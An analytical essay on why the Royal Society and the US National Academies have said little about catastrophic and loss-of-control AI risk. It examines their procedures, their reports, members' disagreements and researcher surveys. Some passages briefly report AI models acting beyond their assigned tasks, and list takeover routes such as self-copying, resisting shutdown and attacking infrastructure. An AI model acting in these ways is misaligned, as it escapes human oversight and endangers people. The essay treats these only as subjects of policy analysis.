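# Why national science academies have said little about catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk

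## How science academies give advice, and what might explain their silence

A national science academy is a self-electing body of leading scientists that honours research and advises its government and the public. The best known are the Royal Society in Britain and the National Academy of Sciences in the United States. Some of their members warn that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, yet the academies' reports on AI barely mention the possibility. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Sir Paul Nurse. *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* begins with their "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI", and Times Higher Education reported it the next day in *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician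 Ben Green (2026) argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how worrying the pace is, without relying on AI companies' claims. Eight days after the letter, the US National Academies, the joint advisory body of the American academies of sciences, engineering and medicine, updated a web page about their own work on AI. On that page, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, Kearney (2026) listed projects on the responsible use of AI in research, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but none on extinction or loss of human control over AI.

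### Who belongs to an academy, and what it publishes

Academy membership is first of all an honour. At the Royal Society, two Fellows nominate a candidate, a committee for the candidate's field examines the work and votes on a shortlist, and then all Fellows may vote. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast. *Standing up for science*, the Society's trustees' report for the year to March 2025, gives the yearly limit as 85 Fellows and 24 Foreign Members. The National Academy of Sciences works under a charter from Congress that President Lincoln signed in 1863, and its existing members also elect the new ones.

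Advising is a separate activity, and advisers need not be members. The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* reports that about 6,000 experts a year, from inside and outside the membership, volunteer for US projects. A Fellow or member who signs a letter or gives an interview does so as an individual. Only certain kinds of document carry the institution's name, and some commit it to a position much more firmly than others.

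The most authoritative form of academy advice in the US is the consensus study. An appointed committee writes the report and agrees on its findings, and outside reviewers check it before release. A standard notice at the front of these reports, for instance in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), describes each one as the institution's position "on the statement of task". The statement of task is the written question that the committee must answer, so the official position covers only that question.

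A rapid expert consultation is a short document that experts write in weeks or months, sometimes less, to answer an urgent question. One committee finished 11 of them within about a month of its first meeting, according to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*. The speed of AI development therefore does not by itself prevent an academy from responding.

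Workshops commit the institution to much less. The National Academies' *Workshops* page defines a workshop as a public event at which invited people discuss a subject. The proceedings record what they said, but the National Academies do not endorse those opinions. Under the National Academies' guidelines, reviewers check proceedings for sentences that a reader might mistake for a shared judgement. A speaker can therefore raise extinction at a workshop, and the academies can publish the remarks, without anyone having decided whether extinction is a serious possibility.

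An academy's president or council can also issue a statement without convening a study committee. In Kearney's overview, for example, Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, calls AI a transformational technology that the academies want to see "pursued and applied safely". Finally, academies write jointly, and each additional signatory is another academy that could object to a sentence in the text. The Royal Society joined statements by the academies of the G7 and G20 countries in 2024/25, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* describes international study panels for which member academies nominate candidates.

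### How a US consensus study comes about

The US academies have published their procedure for developing reports in some detail. The fullest account is a set of guides for committee members and reviewers, one of them from 2005, which the Environmental Protection Agency reprinted in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). The NRC is the National Research Council, the academies' operating arm. A later National Academy of Engineering web page describes the same stages in nearly the same words.

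Most studies start with a request from Congress, a federal agency or a foundation. Others begin with volunteers on the academies' boards, who come up with ideas and then find a sponsor to pay for them. The academies have also been building endowments so that they can take up important subjects without government or foundation support.

Staff and board members then agree on the statement of task with the sponsor, along with the length and cost of the study. The Executive Committee of the Research Council's Governing Board must approve the plan. Its members consider how important and timely the question is, who would read the report and whether there is "an adequate base of scientific knowledge" for a study. They often change the task and occasionally turn a study down. In their current *Principles*, the academies are firmer about evidence. They will not undertake work "for which an evidence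 base is insufficient", or work that looks like advocacy. They also want a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the advice. All of this happens before a committee is formed, so a proposal that fails at this stage produces no report, and an outsider would find it hard to know that it had been made.

Staff look for members only after that, usually seeking 10 to 20 people with the expertise that the statement of task calls for. Sponsors may suggest names but do not choose the members. The president of the National Academy of Sciences appoints them, and federal law requires the academy to publish their names with short biographies and invite comment, as the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) explains in its training material.

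Each nominee fills in a confidential form listing financial and professional ties, relevant intellectual positions and public statements. The committee discusses these in closed session at its first meeting. The academies ordinarily define a conflict of interest as a financial stake that the committee's work could directly affect. A conflict normally disqualifies a person, unless the academies judge it unavoidable and disclose it. They expect members to have a point of view, and they deal with a lopsided committee by adding people. On this reading, an employee of an AI company would often have a conflict, while a professor who has publicly called extinction likely, or called the idea absurd, would only have a point of view. The conflict rule probably restricts the choice of members more in AI than in most sciences, because the companies that build the most advanced systems employ many of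 the people who know them best.

The committee takes evidence in open meetings and deliberates in private, typically over six months to two years. Members who find their statement of task inadequate can petition to change it. Officials examine these petitions carefully because a committee that is well balanced for the original question may be wrong for a new one.

Most committees end with a unanimous report, but they don't have to. In the 2005 guide, the academies ask members to seek consensus "but not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions", and say that an explained disagreement may be more useful than a unanimous finding too limited to help anyone. Each member also has the right to publish a dissenting opinion. Howard Schachman and Keith Yamamoto did so in a report on scientific misconduct, and the National Academies' *Minority Statement* (1992) gives their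 three reasons for refusing to support the report. One was that their colleagues had been equivocal in defining misconduct, the report's central concept.

The guide's separate passage on studies of risk matters a good deal for AI. Agencies often have to decide before the science is conclusive, so the academies accept that committees will rely more on members' "collective experience and reasoned judgment" when data are incomplete. In return, a committee must distinguish conclusions based on evidence from those based on informed judgement, and must state and justify its assumptions. Nothing in the passage prevents a committee with a mandate from assessing a harm that has never occurred.

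In the last stage, review, experts whose names the committee does not know receive the draft and the statement of task. Under the current guidelines, they check that the draft answers the whole question without going beyond it "or the committee's expertise", that evidence and argument support its conclusions, and that it admits uncertainty and avoids advocacy. Reviewers judge whether the reasoning is sound and need not agree with it. The committee must answer every comment but can reject any of them, and one or two independent monitors decide whether the answers are good enough. The sponsor then gets the finished report and cannot suggest changes.

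Sponsors therefore have a lot of influence over the question a committee studies, but almost none over its conclusions. If a committee studying AI and employment wrote a chapter on human extinction, reviewers should flag it as outside the study's scope, however well argued it was.

### How the Royal Society differs

The Royal Society sets its agenda more internally. Its governing Council of 20 to 24 Fellows delegates much of its work to standing committees and working groups, which also include many non-Fellows. One of these "determines and directs" the Society's programme of policy work with the help of an expert advisory committee, according to the Society's *Science Policy Committee* page. The Fellows who run that programme could add extreme risk to it without waiting for a minister or a foundation.

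Money is not an obvious obstacle either. The Society's income in 2024/25 was £157.6 million, including £117.5 million from the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it passes most of its income on to researchers as grants. But it also earned £21.9 million from investments, about half of it from a fund for fellowships, and £11.1 million from publishing and conferences. It spent £6.4 million on scientific advice for policy. Its free reserves were £35.8 million, against a target of £16 million.

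The Royal Society still takes account of what government wants to hear about. Its page *Advising policy makers* describes its advice as independent and also as "tailored to their priorities", meaning those of policymakers. This influence is looser than a statement of task. No rule obliges a committee to follow ministers' priorities, but one that wants ministers to read its report will lean towards subjects they are already dealing with.

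### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

The word "silence" is too broad, because academies have written at length about some dangers of AI. Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by making a weapon. Loss of control means that people cannot depend on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Both are routes to harm, which could be small or enormous. A criminal might use AI to empty one bank account or to start a pandemic, and a system that escapes its operators might waste some computing time or do irreversible damage. Extinction is an outcome that either route could, in principle, lead to. "Extreme risk" here means the risk of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of control.

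The academies have said much more about misuse of AI than about loss of control, and they have said least about extinction. Two of the publications on Kearney's list, the biotechnology report and the cybersecurity consultation, deal with misuse. Misuse might be easier to take on because people have attacked computer networks and built biological weapons before, so a committee can start from that record and ask what AI adds to it. Agencies responsible for those threats also exist already and can commission studies. Loss of control on a catastrophic scale is a conjectural hazard, a harm inferred from theory, models or small tests that has not yet happened at the feared scale. A committee studying human extinction could never have a past case to start from.

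A general dislike of frightening subjects, for example, would not explain this unevenness, because engineered pandemics are also very frightening.

### Five explanations and two rivals

Several features of how academies work could each explain why they have said little about catastrophic and loss-of-control AI risk, and more than one may apply. Each would leave the same gap in the same reports, so telling them apart requires working out what else would be true if each explanation were right.

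The first possible explanation is that the need for consensus makes academies cautious. When 10 to 20 people must agree on a text, they tend to drop whatever some of them find far-fetched. If five members think loss of control is likely and five think it is a fantasy, the easiest compromise is to leave it out. If this explains the silence, extreme risk should appear more often in workshop proceedings and members' own statements, which require no agreement, than in texts that everybody signs. Reports for which the chair alone is responsible should be bolder than committee reports on the same evidence. There should also be an occasional dissent. The philosophical article *Minority reports registering dissent in science* argues that scientific groups should publish a minority report wherever they lack a consensus, and that this need not damage trust in science. The US academies already allow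 minority reports. If no member of an AI committee has ever used one to object that colleagues left out extreme risk, that is mild evidence that nobody fought hard to include it.

Academies may have said little because of their evidentiary norms. They rely on published findings, and for a conjectural hazard those findings are indirect. If this is the reason, academies should have been just as quiet about other dangers that nobody had yet observed, whether in physics, biology or computing, and they should begin to speak as experiments and incidents accumulate. A single careful academy report on an unobserved catastrophe would seriously weaken this explanation. So would the passage on risk in the 2005 guide, if committees follow it. Evidentiary norms are more likely to have an effect at the approval stage than after a committee has been assigned a study, because officials can decline to approve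 a study for lack of evidence.

Academies may say little about loss of control because their committees lack the relevant specialists. A committee on AI and work needs labour economists, and one on AI and biology needs biologists, who may know little about how an AI system could evade its operators. If this explanation is right, panels with several specialists in advanced AI systems should discuss loss of control, and panels without them should omit it even when the question leaves room for it. This is hard to test because staff pick the disciplines to fit the statement of task, so a committee may lack AI safety researchers only because its question did not call for them. A more informative test would compare two panels with similar questions and different members.

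The explanation that follows most directly from the rules is the way sponsors frame their questions. A committee may not go beyond its statement of task, which the sponsor helps to write. If framing explains the silence, a sponsor who asks about extreme risk should get an answer from the same academy, with the same procedures and kind of reviewers. Narrow questions should produce narrow reports even when committee members are privately alarmed, and studies that an academy starts and pays for itself should cover a wider range of topics. If a sponsor asks plainly about extreme risk and the report still avoids it, something else must be the cause.

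The last of the five possible explanations is fear for reputation. Academies have little power apart from their credibility. The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024) calls the quality, integrity and reputation of its work "fundamental" to its role as a trusted adviser. The Royal Society lists damage to its reputation among its principal risks, and it intends to keep giving scientific advice "without advocating policy specifics". An academy that wrongly warned of extinction would be trusted less for decades.

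But concern for reputation could mean fear of a political quarrel or fear of looking foolish. Recent evidence counts against the first, at least in the US. E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* describes a climate report in which the academies supported the scientific basis of federal greenhouse gas rules despite the president's hostility. That report is not a test of the second, because it had an enormous literature behind it. If academies are afraid of looking foolish, we would expect them to avoid the word "extinction" even when a sponsor invites it, prefer formats that do not bind them, and become more willing to speak once respected bodies elsewhere have done so.

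Two competing explanations find no fault with the academies. The first is that scientists disagree about extreme risk, and the academies' silence reflects the state of knowledge. An academy would mislead the public if it announced a consensus that did not exist. But it should respond to disagreement with a report that describes what different experts expect, what they assume, and which observations would settle the matter, as the 2005 guide recommends. If this explanation is right, expert panels that do consider loss of control should be divided, and academies should be able to point to where they have said the question is open. Saying nothing fits this explanation poorly, unless the academies' reliance on consensus also makes them cautious.

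The other rival explanation is that nobody with the standing to request advice on extreme AI risk has wanted it, so nobody has asked. Under sponsors' framing, by contrast, somebody commissions a study of AI but sets its scope to exclude extreme risk. If nobody has asked, we would expect to find no refused requests, and a prompt answer to the first serious one. This explanation is more plausible for the US National Academies, where most work begins with an outside request, than for the Royal Society, whose Science Policy Committee can choose its own subjects. In September 2026, the Royal Society also received a request from 42 of its own Fellows.

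## What academy reports on AI say about extreme risk

American and British academies have published a good deal about AI since 2024, with almost no discussion of extinction or loss of control. A search of their texts for "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "loss of control", "superintelligence" and "alignment" finds mostly incidental uses. The summary of a 2024 US–UK meeting on AI contains "extinctions" once, in a footnote citing a paper on land use. The US academies' main web page on AI contains "superintelligence" once, in the name of a company that sent a speaker to an event. Of the six terms, only "alignment" appears in its technical sense (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), in one line of the summary of a report about jobs.

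A word search can miss relevant passages, because a committee could describe machines escaping human control in other words. Reading how the reports treat very capable future AI is more informative, and the jobs report has the most material on it.

### A study of AI and work

The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) is a consensus study funded by the National Science Foundation. Congress requested it in the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, before ChatGPT existed. The committee had to update a 2017 study of information technology and the workforce by reviewing research on AI's effects on productivity, job stability and inequality, and by identifying open questions and gaps in the data. It met in person in March 2023, and the academies released the report in November 2024.

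Seven of the committee's ten members are economists, including co-chair Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and David Autor of MIT. The other three are AI researchers: co-chair Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Manuela Veloso of J.P. Morgan. The National Academies also disclosed an unavoidable conflict of interest on the committee, which they allowed under an exception in their conflict rule. Given the three AI researchers, ignorance of the technology is a poor explanation for what the committee left out. A more likely explanation is that Congress had asked it about jobs.

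One of the committee's three scenarios for the labour market involves AI far more capable than the systems of its day, which comes to "outcompete humans across nearly all domains". The members thought this unlikely in the near future because of AI's limitations, demographic trends and the potential for new forms of work. They also treated it as an economic problem, in which human labour would lose much of its value and society would have to find another way to distribute income. The summary does not cover whether people could still direct or stop such systems.

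The committee gave a judgement about this scenario even though nobody had observed it, then went on to a third, which it called "more speculative", in which new kinds of work revive the demand for widely held skills. In its findings, the committee recommended "wide error bands" around any view of AI's future, and it also wanted scenario planning to include "radical improvements" in the technology. The workforce chapter opens with the popular fear of a jobless future, to which the committee responded that industrialised countries are "awash in jobs". So the committee was willing to speculate and to consider alarming ideas, as long as they concerned work. This fits the explanation based on sponsors' framing better than the one based on evidentiary norms.

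The line on alignment appears in a list of opportunities for government, where the committee suggests support for basic AI research, "including explainability, alignment, and safety research". Its reason is that markets underinvest in basic research because society gains more from it than private investors do. The committee also proposes research on new harms that AI could cause by accident or through abuse. Both proposals endorse safety research, but neither describes what might happen if that research fails. The risks to society named in the summary are discrimination, political instability, and threats to privacy and national security. In one finding, the committee treats concerns like these mainly as something that will affect how fast AI changes the workforce.

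The report's news release, *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (Blatt 2024), quotes Brynjolfsson calling AI powerful but "still a tool to be directed by humans". His point was that citizens, companies and governments can choose how to use the technology. People who worry about loss of control doubt the premise that humans can direct AI, at least for future systems. A committee that starts from that premise will look for danger in how people use AI, and will have little reason to ask whether AI might act against their wishes.

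The reviewers included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, the economist Anton Korinek and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Their comments remain confidential, so outsiders would not know if one of them wanted a passage on loss of control.

### AI as an instrument of research

Much of the academies' other work on AI is about how scientists use it. In 2024, as Kearney recounts, the National Academy of Sciences convened experts to consider how researchers could use AI responsibly while keeping to long-standing scientific norms. *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*, the resulting editorial in the academy's journal, sets out five principles: disclosing the use of AI, verifying what it produces, documenting AI-generated data, attending to ethics and equity, and continued monitoring with public engagement. The headline of the news release, on the National Academies'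 *Artificial Intelligence* page, calls for "human accountability and responsibility". Here, that means scientists using a system that does roughly what they ask must answer for the work they do with it.

The following month, the National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society held a two-day forum in London on AI in science. According to the National Academy of Sciences' summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*, the organisers did not want the meeting to produce conclusions or recommendations, and the opinions are the speakers' own. The need for consensus should therefore have had little effect, yet none of the six search terms appears in the summary apart from the footnote on land use. The risks that came up were opaque models, biased or irreproducible results, environmental costs, commercial influence and poor access to tools.

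Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, came up in one talk. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, discussed its "myths and realities" and tried to dispel exaggerated expectations, such as the idea that it "thinks". The philosopher Shannon Vallor told the audience that generative AI could not produce anything truly novel. AI's results in mathematics have since made that judgement out of date. If many participants saw the technology this way in 2024, they would have had little reason to discuss losing control of it.

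The last speaker was Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who has warned about existential risks for decades. According to the summary, he spoke about astronomical data, robots in space and the possibility that AI will find physical theories beyond human intuition, though the summary is not verbatim and he may have said more. The mathematician Terence Tao also spoke, presenting a report by the US president's science advisers on AI in research. He stressed that AI should complement scientists, not replace them. Two years later, in a note above Green's post, Tao supported the fellows' letter and explained that his work with AI companies had made him ineligible to sign it. The consensus explanation predicts that people will speak more boldly where nobody has to agree, so the forum is mild evidence against it. The choice of subject seems to have mattered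 more, since the organisers had invited people to discuss AI in science.

The Royal Society's main report of that year, *Science in the age of AI*, has the same subject. It examines how deep learning and large language models are changing the nature and methods of scientific inquiry. The Society's experts had consulted more than a hundred scientists, worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and taken part in meetings on AI safety. Alison Noble, who chaired the working group, presented the report at the London forum. The main themes she described were changing skills, collaboration between disciplines, access to AI, trust in its results and ethical use, and extreme risk was not among them. An outside sponsor's question cannot explain the omission, as it might for the American committee on work, because the Society runs its own policy programme.

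The Society's 2017 report on machine learning looked at its potential over the next five to ten years. Such a short horizon gives a committee a respectable reason to leave out machines far more capable than those of its time, whatever its members think about them. The Society's public events still had a similar emphasis in 2026. The Royal Society's *The Future of Science with AI* (2026) announced a discussion that May between Noble, the Society's president Paul Nurse, and Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis. The challenges on the programme were uneven data, transparency, proprietary AI tools, access to resources and a shortage of skills.

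### What the US academies chose to list in September 2026

By September 2026, the argument about extreme risk from AI was prominent in the news. On 14 September, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted the industry to slow down. Amodei had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had complained publicly that existential threats were receiving too little attention. In July, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed cases of their models acting on their own, beyond the tasks they had been given.

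Ten days after that article, the US academies updated the overview of their work. Kearney opens it by acknowledging that worries about the newest models "have been dominating headlines of late", and places the academies "at the forefront" of efforts to understand what AI means for researchers and society. The overview cites as evidence the 2024 editorial, the report on work and the two publications on misuse, in biotechnology and cybersecurity. Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, adds that the academies have "played a leading role" whenever a breakthrough technology has emerged, and that they always look for opportunities to explore its safe use.

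So the overview is a reply to a set of headlines, but it leaves out extinction and loss of control, the two fears most responsible for those headlines. The publications on misuse address part of what people were worried about, since Veiga's article also covers criminals who might use AI to spread a deadly disease.

Kearney also leaves out the academies' own 2025 report on machine-learning safety, which is odd for a page with "safety" in its title. The omission is a reason to be careful about using the overview as evidence. The overview is a communications officer's selection of highlights, with a link to more, so a subject missing from it may still appear elsewhere in the academies' work. It does show which work the institution wanted to put forward when the public was asking about AI safety.

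Format may also limit what the academies can say quickly. A rapid expert consultation could in principle have followed the July incidents within weeks. But these consultations contain no policy recommendations, and the National Academies reserve them for "narrowly focused topics that can be supported by a body of evidence". A consultation on what the July incidents revealed would probably meet that standard, but one on whether AI could end human civilisation would be much less likely to.

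### Committees that can choose their own subjects

The US academies have set up one body that does not need to wait for a sponsor's question, the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Emerging Impacts*. Under its terms, the committee "will itself identify topics for deeper exploration", which it can discuss itself or pass on to workshops, rapid expert consultations or consensus studies. Its description mentions concerns about AI's "adverse consequences and long-term risks", a phrase broad enough to include extinction, then directs the committee towards national competitiveness, national security and the responsibilities of AI researchers.

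The committee's web page lists it as "in formation" and gives no chosen topic. Its existence therefore cannot count as a counterexample, but it matters for the claim that nobody has asked, because the committee's members, once appointed, could put loss of control on the agenda themselves. A full consensus study would still need money and the Governing Board's approval, and the page includes an invitation to potential sponsors to get in touch. A discussion or workshop would be much easier to arrange.

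A second committee, the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Use of AI in Science*, is internally funded, so it better shows what the academies do when they pay for the work themselves. It covers research integrity, reproducibility, transparency, authorship and peer review. Its task also includes "alignment", meaning whether research is in line with society's values. If sponsors were the only thing keeping extreme risk out of academy work, we might expect internal money to go to it at least occasionally. The committee's agenda suggests that the academies' own priorities are close to those of their sponsors, though one committee is weak evidence and academies have an obvious interest in the health of research.

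### The nearest things to counterexamples

The US academies' page on AI lists more than thirty items going back to 2022, on subjects as varied as cancer care, electricity supply, weather forecasting and school tests. Two of them come closer to loss of control than the rest. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, from April 2022, is classed as a perspective, not a report, so its argument does not commit the institution. The other is a 2024 feature with Brian Christian, author of *The Alignment Problem*. Both fit the consensus explanation fairly well, because a perspective or an interview does not need anyone else's agreement. They also show that the academies do not treat control as a taboo subject.

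At the Royal Society, the event most likely to have covered extreme risk was a meeting on AI on 29 October 2026, six weeks after the fellows' letter. More than 300 mathematicians and others attended, and Ben Green, who had publicised the letter, was one of the two organisers. The Society published a summary note on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on the computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog, reproduces the Society's description of the event. The subjects were mathematical discovery, checking proofs, the importance of human understanding, publishing, recognition and the prospects of early-career researchers.

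Extreme risk does not appear in that description, though someone at the meeting may well have raised it, given who was there. Even so, the note would only record opinions, which is much weaker than the Society taking a position. The meeting shows that the Society can act quickly on AI when the subject is the future of a discipline.

Another place to look for a warning is Nurse's latest Anniversary Day Address. Curry (2026), in *The Musk-shaped holes in the Anniversary Day Address*, quotes a commitment to "ensuring the responsible use of new technologies", which is too general to count as a statement on extreme risk. Stephen Curry chose the extracts to support his objection to Elon Musk's fellowship, so they cannot establish what Nurse did or did not tell the fellows about AI.

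### What is missing, and from where

| Document | Year | Sponsor or organiser | Question | Treatment of extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* | 2025 | National Science Foundation, at the request of Congress | How will AI affect work, productivity and inequality? | The summary names alignment once, as a research topic. The committee thinks AI that outcompetes people at nearly everything is unlikely soon |
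| Editorial on scientific integrity | 2024 | National Academy of Sciences | How can researchers use AI responsibly? | The five principles concern research practice |
| National Academy of Sciences, summary of the US–UK forum | 2024 (meeting) | National Academy of Sciences and Royal Society | How is AI changing science? | None; one talk on the "myths and realities" of artificial general intelligence |
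| Royal Society, *Science in the age of AI* | 2024 | Royal Society | How is AI changing the nature and methods of research? | Not among the main themes that its chair presented |
| Kearney, overview of US academy work | 2026 | US National Academies | What have the academies done on AI progress and safety? | None; two of the listed works concern misuse |
| Summary note on mathematics and AI | 2026 | Royal Society | How will AI change mathematics? | Not among the subjects in the Society's description |

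The US National Academies and the Royal Society have been silent only in the narrow sense that none of their documents in the table, which date from 2024 to 2026, makes human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI a main theme. The documents are a consensus study, an editorial, a report by a Royal Society working group, two records of meetings and an institutional overview, so the lack of emphasis is not limited to texts that a committee has to agree on. For the consensus study, this claim is based on the summary, where a committee puts what it most wants policymakers to read, so a passing remark in a later chapter would not change it much.

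The claim covers only the American and British academies as institutions, not what their individual fellows and members say. It also excludes misuse, on which the US academies have published separately, and safety in the engineering sense, the subject of their 2025 machine-learning report. The academies of Germany, France, China, Canada and Australia choose their subjects under their own rules, and a joint statement by the G7 academies needs several institutions to agree, so the American and British record does not show what any of these bodies has said about extreme risk.

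## What academy members and AI researchers say about extreme risk

Members of national science academies disagree about extreme AI risk, sometimes sharply and in public. That would be a reasonable excuse for the academies to say so little about it if members disputed whether there is any risk at all. It would be a weaker excuse if they only argued about the size of the risk, because a committee could describe that as an ordinary scientific dispute.

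### Members who have warned

The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All three are Fellows of the Royal Society. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the signatories as a "historic coalition" of AI experts, philosophers, economists, physicists and others.

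The Center wanted to publicize how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, and no call for a law or a pause. A signature therefore shows that a scientist thinks extinction from AI is worth working to prevent, but not whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

Two of the other signatories, Erik Brynjolfsson and Eric Horvitz, served on the National Academies' committee on AI and work, whose report leaves extinction out of its summary. The committee's statement of task is a much better explanation for the omission than disbelief by these two members, which their signatures rule out. They may also have raised the subject and failed to persuade their colleagues.

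Much earlier, in 2012, the former Royal Society president Martin Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies threats of extinction from present and future technology. Counting the 42 mathematicians who wrote to Paul Nurse, well over forty Fellows have now publicly expressed serious concern. That is a small fraction of the Society's roughly 1,800 Fellows and Foreign Members, but most of the others have not said publicly what they think.

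Outside the academies, recent warnings from AI researchers have been more specific than the 2023 sentence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

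### Members who doubt the warnings

Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician and member of the National Academy of Sciences, argues the sceptical case at length in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He calls it irresponsible to predict that human-level AI will soon kill everyone. He mainly criticises the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one still, until its makers lose control of the process. The statistician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965 as the last invention humans would need to make.

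Klainerman accepts that some systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a learning framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that engineers use to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman thinks none of this comes close to a self-sustaining process. He compares building one to trying to make life from ordinary chemicals, where biologists have produced many of the components over seventy years but still cannot assemble them into a working cell.

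Klainerman also doubts that training can produce fundamentally new ideas. Developers train an AI system by giving it an objective, such as predicting the next word, and adjusting it to reduce its errors. He asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution, and thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion have to answer this. Other mathematicians expect much more from AI. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that AI would surpass humans at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions.

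This argument is partly right, because proving famous theorems does not show that a machine can redesign itself without help. But people could lose control of AI well before it became fully autonomous. *Pacing the Frontier* raised the concern that automated research would go too fast for people to follow, which could happen even if humans still chose the goals. A system could also do great damage without inventing a new science. Being much better than people at hacking, persuasion or planning might be enough. The comparison with biology is also weak, because engineers already have working AI systems and make them more capable every few months, while biologists have not yet built a cell.

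Sceptics also complain that nobody has specified how AI would cause extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) at least outlines two broad routes, in which people use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. A system that had escaped control might copy itself, resist being shut down, attack infrastructure or help someone develop a biological weapon. Such actions could cause mass death, but killing every human being would be far harder than killing a million, and a list of dangerous abilities does not explain how a system would do it. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about extinction than against claims about loss of control. A system that people could no longer stop might do permanent harm without killing everyone, and a committee could study that possibility without first describing how AI would cause extinction.

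Other doubts concern physical limits and motives. Even the self-improving AI that Klainerman considers implausible would need computers, electricity and data, all of which people now supply. People could therefore intervene if they noticed the problem in time and could manage without the system. They might hesitate if hospitals and banks depended on it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a member of the National Academy of Sciences, argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves. The usual reply is that even without such a desire, a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Researchers can investigate by experiment whether real systems will pursue goals that persistently, so evidence could help resolve this part of the disagreement.

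Many critics worry less about the science of extinction than about how talk of it affects public debate. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters on AI thought the letters neglected the problems AI was already causing. Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, pointed out that some prominent signatories ran the companies building the technology and could have paused it themselves. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson saw the extinction statement as an attempt to interfere with regulation. Company executives may well have had such motives, but retired professors such as Hinton had much less to gain. Even if warnings of extinction crowd other AI problems out of newspapers, a report on loss of control would hardly displace the US academies' other work on AI.

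### What surveys of AI researchers found

Essays and open letters come from people with strong opinions. To find out what less vocal researchers think, the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI venues in autumn 2023. It invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered, roughly one in seven. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question.

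That median means that half the answers were 5% or lower and half were 5% or higher, not that respondents agreed the risk was about 5%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times as large, because some people gave much higher figures. Since the lower half averaged at most 5%, the upper half must have averaged at least about 27%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A committee of ten chosen at random from these people would, on average, include four or five who put the risk at 10% or more.

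About two-thirds of them thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. A committee of such people would disagree about probabilities, but many members on each side would already accept that the other side might be right.

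The low response rate makes all these figures uncertain. If 38% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited could range from about 5%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to above 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone are not enough to determine the true share.

The bias might run in either direction. At least one sceptic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that their framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. If many other sceptics also declined, the survey overstated concern. The choice of respondents can matter a lot. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a median of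 about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, though the two surveys were also more than two years apart and the Harvard question specified "unimpeded" AI development.

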